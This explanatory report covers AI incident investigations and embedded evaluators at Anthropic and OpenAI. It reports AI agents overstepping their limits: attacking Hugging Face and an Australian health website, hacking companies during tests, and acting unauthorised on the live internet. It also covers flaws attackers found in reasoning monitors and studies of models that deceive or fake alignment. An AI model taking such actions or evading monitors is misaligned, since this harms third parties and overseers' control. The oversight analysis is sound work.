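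One of OpenAI's main responses to the incident was to monitor models' reasoning more closely. In October, METR and Redwood reported flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which one employee from each organisation had found in three weeks of attacks on it. Their report gave the public some of the evidence about the repairs that the August inquiry had left out. But if the monitoring misses another attack, METR will now have to account for its own tests.

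### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test sessions. In July it announced that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during security tests, after a mistake had connected the models to the open internet. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. CNA reports that Anthropic had overlooked a set of sessions in its first search. An outside investigator given only the results of that search would also have missed the fourth case.

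Anthropic said in the September announcement that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The terms are broader than OpenAI's in at least two ways. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic could therefore still end the inquiry by refusing an extension, even if METR wanted to continue.

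Anthropic had already offered a diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. The company blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. It also described changes it had made during the previous month. METR did not help to produce the explanation or the changes, so it is in a better position to test them than if it had first advised on them.

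A related case would be more awkward to investigate, because a full inquiry would have to examine how the evaluator ran its test as well as how the developer's model behaved. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the model had internet access by design. Anthropic left the incident out of its September analysis and planned to assess it separately.

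METR continued its other work for Anthropic during the investigation. It published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and its two reviews of the August risk report in October and November. The investigators have better access than they had at OpenAI, but METR also has more current ties to the company they are investigating.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR's list of posts on 23 November included no report on the Anthropic incidents, but this is weak evidence of a delay because the list also omitted the August report on OpenAI. The OpenAI inquiry was much shorter, yet writing, comments and redactions still took ten days after the last visit. METR now has far more confidential material to clear with Anthropic before it can publish.

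## Standing bodies that review incidents and set lessons

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose METR to investigate their agents and agreed the terms after the harm was done. A standing body would have its staff and rules ready before an incident, and a law could entitle it to evidence without the company's consent. Three American organisations show how much such bodies can differ. AI developers fund the Frontier Model Forum to share safety information among themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board brought officials and company experts together to study major hacks, until the government dismissed its members in January 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

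| | Frontier Model Forum | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | AI developers | Federal government | Federal government |
| Who takes part | Six developers | Officials and company experts, part-time | Five full-time members and a permanent staff |
| Can it compel evidence? | No | No | Yes |
| What the public sees | General guidance | Findings and recommendations | Facts, causes and recommendations |
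| Can it order changes? | No | No | No |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes it as an "industry-supported non-profit", so it depends on the companies whose failures it would need to discuss.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. They agreed to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

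The techniques that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face would fit this scheme, but OpenAI's own mistakes fit less well. In June its staff had wrongly decided that an alert gave no reason to stop the test, and a bad decision by staff isn't obviously a flaw in a model, a threat to one or a capability. Other developers could learn at least as much from that decision as from the agents' methods.

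The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had improved their systems as a result. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no count and no example specific enough for an outsider to check. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of how the agreement is used as unclear, and they remain so. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether members used them to warn each other about the agent incidents of 2026. Members have good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but fewer reasons to withhold a general lesson, such as that a test network needs better isolation.

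The agreement also lets members use shared material both to train safer models and to evaluate them, so a good score may show only that a model has been trained to resist known attacks.

The Forum publishes technical reports and policy briefs, and it advises governments. It published its brief on incidents in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, and presented the same material at a NIST workshop the week the brief came out. The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. It would reserve compulsory reporting for defined, serious incidents and leave near misses mainly to voluntary channels. It wants the companies that must report to help write the definitions, and it warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports.

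The point about deadlines is a good one, since OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motive was wrong. A company could still report the bare facts at once and the causes later. The narrow definitions are harder to defend, because they can leave out incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which was one of the most instructive of the year. California officials decided that the attack fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. GovAI wants compulsory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

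The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes for having outsiders assess its members: confirming the developer's own work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The third makes the assessor part of the developer's testing effort. An assessor who designs a biology test for a company one year and confirms the company's biology results the next would be reviewing their own work, and the Forum's report sets no rule against this.

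The Forum asks for independent judgement and sound methods. It also says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and that outside assessments complement internal processes but do not replace them. Developers choose when to bring assessors in and how deep the assessments go. The report doesn't settle the terms that mattered most in METR's work for OpenAI: who pays, who may publish, and what happens when developer and assessor disagree about how much information is necessary.

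### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it the next year. Its members came from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and from companies that make software or sell security services. The board relied on companies to cooperate because it could not demand documents.

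Members recused themselves from reviews in which they had a conflict of interest. Deputy chair Heather Adkins of Google stepped aside when the board examined a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, because Google competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch served as deputy chair for that review. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but left it in 2020.

The board reviewed an intrusion at Microsoft in which hackers linked to China used a stolen digital key to read the email of senior American officials. In April 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation for the theft of the key, admitted to the board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it only the following March, after repeated questions. METR had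 no mandate to make such findings about OpenAI.

Critics still objected that company members would be judging competitors and customers. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, records a hearing about the board's future. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, wanted investigators to have subpoena power because companies may have profits to protect. John Miller, who represented a technology trade group, disagreed. The Washington Times (2024) noted that members without conflicts of interest would be hard to find, because cybersecurity specialists move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients.

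The government had more control over the board than companies did, though company ties drew much of the criticism. Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers reached federal agencies through a software update. It instead began with a flaw in a widely used program called Log4j and never reviewed SolarWinds. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Four senators asked for the board's return that May, according to MLex's *Democratic US senators call on DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025). An administration can shut down a board that exists by executive order in the middle of an investigation, even if the members handle their own conflicts of interest carefully.

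### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, reasoning that an investigator must be free to criticise the agencies that regulate transport.

Two DC-10 accidents had recently shown how a regulator's decisions can contribute to a crash. In 1972 a cargo door blew open in flight, but the pilots landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the FAA accepted an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering them. Two years later a cargo door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. If the FAA had investigated that crash, it would have had to judge its own agreement with the manufacturer.

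The same conflict would have arisen after a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without adequate separation and for failing to act on recommendations to move them (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

The NTSB needs the knowledge of the companies it investigates, which it gets through what it calls the party system. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to send technical staff, who help examine the wreckage and establish the facts under an NTSB investigator. Parties cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They do not help write the analysis, but they may submit proposed conclusions, which the NTSB makes public. If OpenAI had been a party to such an inquiry, it could have argued about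 emphasis, but readers would have seen its arguments.

Parties to an NTSB investigation must not release investigative information without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system, after Tesla published details of the crash. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

Separating facts from analysis doesn't fully remove a company's influence. In a 2000 study for the NTSB, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned that parties expecting lawsuits had an interest in the investigation's outcome. They might steer investigators towards some facts and away from others. The risk would be greater with AI. Investigators can take possession of a wrecked plane, but an AI developer holds the logs, the model and often the tools for reading them. OpenAI's early selections of transcripts left out most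 of the agents behind the attack. A board for AI would need to copy records itself and have staff who could tell when some were missing.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. Since 2008 it has recommended that aircraft carry equipment that receives the locations of nearby aircraft. WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026) reports that this still wasn't standard. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators that a bill requiring the technology would have prevented the Washington collision, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). The Senate had passed the bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short in the House under a fast-track procedure. In April 2026 the House passed its own bill 396 to 10, and in late July the two chambers were still negotiating.

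Eighteen years is a long time to wait for a safety device, but because the NTSB neither writes the rules nor certifies aircraft, it can report that a rule failed without criticizing its own decision. It would still have to review its own advice if a crash involved equipment it had spent years promoting, though the FAA would have made the rule and the manufacturer would have built the equipment.

### Proposals for an AI incident board

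Two bills in Congress would create something similar for AI. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, proposed a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. It would have subpoena power and publish its findings but would not regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also accept voluntary, anonymous reports of near misses.

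In November, Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. The bill would create a board within the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to review major cyber incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and access to information. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and could not assign civil or criminal liability.

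Markey's design is closer to the NTSB and seems more independent. A board inside CISA would work within the department that dismissed the last one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices in October for handling incidents in AI training. If a developer followed those practices and its agents still escaped, the board would have to judge whether its own parent agency's advice was at fault. But the House bill has support from both parties, and a weaker board may be easier to get through Congress.

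Both bills are mainly about cybersecurity, so they would suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They fit less well when a model does harm without hacking anything. Hoefer describes how a Claude model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department said its systems were never compromised. A board limited to cyber incidents might not review that case, although both incidents involved a failure to keep a test away from the real world.

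GovAI proposes compulsory independent investigations after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also specify which records developers must keep, and would check whether they had carried out their repairs. EU rules do not require such investigations, though OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about Hugging Face. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has suggested a smaller start. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* describes a plan, modelled on aviation, for willing countries to agree on incident categories and share reports.

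After OpenAI agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, the prime minister's department led a multi-agency review that made 18 recommendations. The government accepted them and plans a regulator with compulsory incident notification, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The review didn't depend on OpenAI to commission it, but it was a single inquiry, and the regulator doesn't exist yet.

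Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. However, FINRA works under a federal regulator, while the AI companies' plan currently has no government oversight, so the companies could end up deciding who is qualified to audit them.

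Confidentiality is a common objection to a public board. A report might reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat an incident, and companies might say less if their candour could expose them to lawsuits. In transport, American law partly addresses the fear of lawsuits by keeping NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages. The ROOT CAUSE Act's bar on assigning liability is weaker, because plaintiffs might still cite the board's findings. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Such protection should cover only the report. If it also covered the conduct described, companies could escape responsibility by confessing first.

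Speed may be a harder problem. The NTSB took about a year to determine the cause of the Washington collision, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face attack. By the time a board finished a report on an AI incident, the developer might have replaced the model several times. The NTSB eases this problem by publishing early facts, usually within about a month, and making urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation. An AI board could do the same. Some lessons would also stay useful after a model is replaced, because a company that ignores alerts about one model may ignore them about the next.

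The shortage of experts affects every design. Under the party system, a board can draw on a developer's engineers without letting them write the conclusions, but it still needs people of its own who understand what those engineers say. It therefore has to pay permanent staff enough to stay. Borrowing experts from other developers would recreate the Cyber Safety Review Board's problem, and METR's staff would have conflicts of interest wherever they had tested the model or its safeguards.

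No standing public body dedicated to investigating AI incidents appears to have the power to compel evidence yet. The NTSB can compel it when AI is involved in a transport accident, and courts and some regulators can demand documents for their own purposes. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory access to models and compulsory incident reporting among the gaps in the law. The White House's AI task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, but it was still designing the reporting process, and receiving a company's account does not by itself enable the task force to check it.

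### Shared alerts under the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments and AI companies to sign the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The signers promised to strengthen early warnings and notifications of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). They also promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository.

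Cross-border alerts could help a great deal. If agents from one company are attacking websites in several countries, each victim may see only a small part of the attack. But the signers agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, so they haven't settled who would receive an alert or pass it on. Participants also named common standards for reporting serious incidents as a priority, which suggests that they don't yet share a definition of "serious". Under a definition like California's, the Hugging Face attack might not have triggered an alert.

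The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Even with a prompt alert, other governments would learn only what the developer knew and chose to share. Anthropic missed one of its own incidents on its first search, and the Call gives nobody outside a company the power to search its records for incidents it has missed.

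## METR's team inside Anthropic

Under the Paris Call, each developer still searches its own records for incidents. An evaluator working inside the company could search them too, and might notice a problem before it did harm. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit such evaluators, and by mid-October six METR employees had desks at Anthropic.

### The September pledges

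Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge in an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to the French technology site Clubic. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

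The pledges widened what outsiders would assess, which had usually been a particular model, safeguard or report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic said embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which METR could not do in its August inquiry at OpenAI.

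Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase made clear who could remove a paragraph from a report. A month after the pledges, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) still listed funding, access and reporting lines as open questions.

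### Negotiations over publication

The companies took a tougher position in private than in public. Two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Both companies worried that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The first idea would have undone much of the benefit of being inside, because an engineer who doubts a safety decision is less likely to admit it with a colleague listening. According to Reuters, METR published a proposal on 14 October for private interviews with staff, timely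 publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

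These replies don't contradict the report that on 5 October both companies wanted more control. Anthropic was describing its current conversations, and it confirmed that it still wanted approval rights over newcomers. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, unless the promise covered only evaluators Anthropic already trusted.

Trade secrets make this difficult even when everyone acts in good faith. For instance, knowing the amount of computing power behind a model helps an evaluator judge how capable the next one might be, and would help a competitor do the same. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, the companies control the access evaluators depend on and so have leverage over what the evaluators report.

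A company can also have a good deal of influence over a text even when the evaluator has the final say. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's September summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, and that METR approved the final version.

### The terms of 15 October

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in the post *An update on independent evaluators*. The six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

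METR's team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material, or the architecture of Anthropic's models, meaning how their internal parts are arranged. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

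The first two exclusions seem unlikely to hide much about how dangerous a model is, although privileged papers could matter after an incident. The third could matter a lot, because a model's architecture affects how much it can work out without writing down its reasoning. METR has repeatedly asked whether people can rely on written reasoning to catch a model with bad aims. If an architecture change at Anthropic made that reasoning less informative, the resident team would need to know, but it would have to ask and might not know there was anything to ask about.

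METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR had asked in March for an end to the general veto.

Readers cannot see the redacted text, so they cannot judge for themselves whether METR is right to call a redaction unjustified. This weakens METR's right to object. But a public complaint would still embarrass Anthropic, so the company has a reason to redact only what it can defend to people who have seen the text.

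An information barrier separates the residents from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the residents' work. This limits leaks, but it can weaken METR's other assessments. A colleague outside the barrier could review one of Anthropic's risk reports and accept a claim that the residents already had reason to doubt.

The barrier does not remove the threat of self-review either. METR (2026) reported that its March pilot inside Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring and security, some of which Anthropic then fixed. The residents may now have to judge those fixes.

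The residency could also let METR influence Anthropic's work without anyone recording it. METR's outside reviews recorded its objections in writing, but a resident who mentions a flawed test to an engineer over lunch may get it fixed that afternoon. That is good for safety, but unless the residents kept a log, readers of a later report describing the improved test would not learn that METR had helped to improve it.

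### Three tiers of evaluators

METR's terms are the most generous of three sets that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and the evaluator can dispute this publicly | None |
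| Third | Much like an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Anthropic starts newer partners on tighter terms to see whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

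Some caution is reasonable, because a leak about biological weapons could do damage. But SecureBio is on probation, and its promotion depends on Anthropic's opinion of it. It also needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Even if Anthropic judged it only on discretion and competence, SecureBio might wonder whether a harsh review would count against it. If Anthropic withholds approval, the public may never learn what SecureBio concluded.

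Anthropic has also set out four conditions that outside evaluators of the most advanced models should meet. They need enough expertise to recognise when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be well aligned. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the developer, have access to information about how it trained and protected its models, and be free to publish. First-tier evaluators are by design not free to publish, so on Anthropic's own definition SecureBio's current work is a trial run for independent evaluation.

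### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators send people to work there and spot dangerous behaviour before it hurts the public.

METR's residents do work like bank examiners, in that they can read internal documents, question staff, and follow a decision over weeks instead of reconstructing it later from a report. They are also freer to share what they find, since they are there partly to inform the public, while American examiners' findings about a particular bank are mostly confidential by law.

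METR's team has much less power than American bank examiners. Federal law entitles examiners to see a bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. METR can see only what its agreement with Anthropic allows, and it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. If Anthropic ignored a warning from the team, METR could publish it, subject to redactions, and hope that customers, investors or governments reacted.

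Regulators also decide who examines a bank, and the bank cannot send the examiners away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and admitted it voluntarily. This difference probably matters more than who pays. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, runs mainly on fees from those banks, but a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes an examiner's report. METR covers its own costs at Anthropic but can work there only as long as the company allows it.

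Regulators also commonly rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to one bank. Rotating evaluators between AI companies would be hard. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI takes knowledge that Anthropic wants to keep from OpenAI, which is why the negotiators discussed limits on working at both. Such limits protect secrets, but they make it more likely that the same few people will stay in one office and grow close to the company's staff. METR could rotate its own staff through the residency, but each replacement would need time to learn how Anthropic works, and METR would have fewer people left who had never worked there.

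### What six people can cover

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the bank comparison counts against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag, for *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and whatever it doesn't reach to go unreviewed. He would still rather have the six than nobody. John Strand, who owns another security company, was more enthusiastic and said companies rarely volunteer for this.

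Krell is right about the volume. Six people who each read 50 test sessions a day and did nothing else would need 470 working days to read the 141,006 that Anthropic searched in July. By then, the company would have replaced the models several times. AI can do much of the reading, as it did in METR's inquiry at OpenAI, but residents who used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude would have to check its work carefully.

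More people would help, but numbers alone don't guarantee much. In 2012 the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and the bank still lost about $6 billion on trades made in London. A small team can be useful if it asks narrow questions and chooses them itself. It could pick 20 safety decisions at random and trace each from the first test result to the final approval, or take one claim from a risk report and examine all the evidence behind it.

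Six people can find out that a particular claim is wrong, but they cannot establish that Anthropic has no serious problems. If METR reported finding none during the residency, that would mean little unless it also explained how much it had looked at. Krell suggests watching whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. That seems a fair test, although METR would have to find people for the job.

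### Accenture's Faculty

Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's relationship to Anthropic is very different from METR's. On 18 September Anthropic announced that Faculty would attack its models to expose flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture agreed in January to buy Faculty, a British company with about 400 staff that has worked closely with the government, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

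Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, and Accenture also earns money from its joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) said when it announced the group that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Faculty concluded that Claude was too unreliable to run unsupervised in a customer's systems, Accenture would be publishing bad news about a product that thousands of its own consultants had recently been trained to install.

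On the day of the Faculty announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum released an open letter that would rule out this arrangement. NPR describes the Forum as an industry group and names its chair as Conrad Stosz, who works at the nonprofit evaluator Transluce. According to AFP, the letter sets these minimum conditions for organisations that embed evaluators:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern them.
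- They should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- They should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

The letter also calls for broad access, independent control over findings and protection from retaliation. More than 100 researchers signed it at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. By October it had more than 200 signatures.

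Accenture plainly breaks the second condition, but there is no sign that it breaks the other two. The Forum's members would gain from a rule that shuts out a huge consulting firm, since they do the same kind of work, but that doesn't make the rule bad.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the company helps businesses and governments use AI across many industries and will bring that knowledge to its tests. Anthropic says it is paying for the work because it is important and urgent, and it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Until then, it plans to try different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Faculty can work for other developers.

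The argument from urgency is a decent defence of paying an evaluator, since no public fund exists and few nonprofits can afford to staff a team inside a developer. It is a weaker defence of making the evaluator part of a firm that sells Claude. Experience with business customers is useful for testing how well safeguards work in an office, but much less useful for testing whether a model in training has learned to deceive people.

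Accenture does have one reason to learn about Claude's faults early: it installs Claude for clients, who will complain to Accenture if Claude damages their systems. But it may prefer to fix those faults quietly, and Anthropic approves new evaluators' reports before publication. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

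The direct payments may matter more to Faculty than to its parent, Accenture, which had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year and could easily survive losing Anthropic's evaluation work. If half of Anthropic's minimum investment went to Faculty, that would be $100 million a year, or $250,000 for each of the 400 people who worked there in January. Managers who had built a business around that income would be reluctant to risk it.

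Anthropic's October announcement somewhat reduced Accenture's role in the plan. In September the company had said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and had introduced Accenture as the first of them. By October METR was the only evaluator with that access, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as at an early stage, with narrower rights to see material and publish. METR should have the better terms because it is the more independent evaluator.

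METR's independence has critics too, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so the concern is that many people at both organisations come from the same AI safety movement and may share assumptions that an outsider would question. Faculty's staff may be less likely to share them. An evaluator as distant from the movement as Faculty and as financially independent of Anthropic as METR would be better than either.

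### What METR has published so far

On 5 November, three weeks after the residency became public, METR published two reports on Anthropic that came from an earlier project rather than the residency. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the project began well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

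The terms also differed, since Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR acknowledged that the redactions meant the public had to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason, but also a convenient one for a company preparing to go public, because the information is commercially valuable.

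The residency's narrower categories might not have saved that evidence. Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and if the agreed categories include them, the residents could have to cut much the same material from a report on the same subject. They would, however, gain the right to say that a particular cut was unjustified. So the wording of the categories matters at least as much as the absence of a veto.

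In its November work, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The finding depended on inside access, because nobody could have discovered the understatement from the public version alone.

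In early December METR's front page featured the study of Anthropic's acceleration and the Hugging Face inquiry, but no report from the residency. Seven weeks had passed since the announcement, and the acceleration study alone took about 11 weeks, so the lack of a report means little.

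## OpenAI's four embedded evaluators and the dismissals of October 2026

Anthropic gave METR's team broad access to its safety work. OpenAI instead chose four evaluators and agreed on a narrower question with each. It announced them on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, two months after Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The four are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who train and supervise them. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave. Goodfire is a startup that works on interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour by examining the computations inside it.

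About six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators get much of their information from such employees, so the dismissals could affect what the four teams find out.

### The four engagements

Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Three of the evaluators will work with unreleased models or checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

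| Evaluator | Question | Length | Access | Main audience | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months, with six people | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | The public and OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
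| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased; their raw reasoning; selected tests and safety cases | The public and the board's Safety and Security Committee | One report; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
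| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | The public and OpenAI | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal computations reveal about faults during training? | No end date reported | Internal models and systems, including signals from training runs | OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work proceeds |

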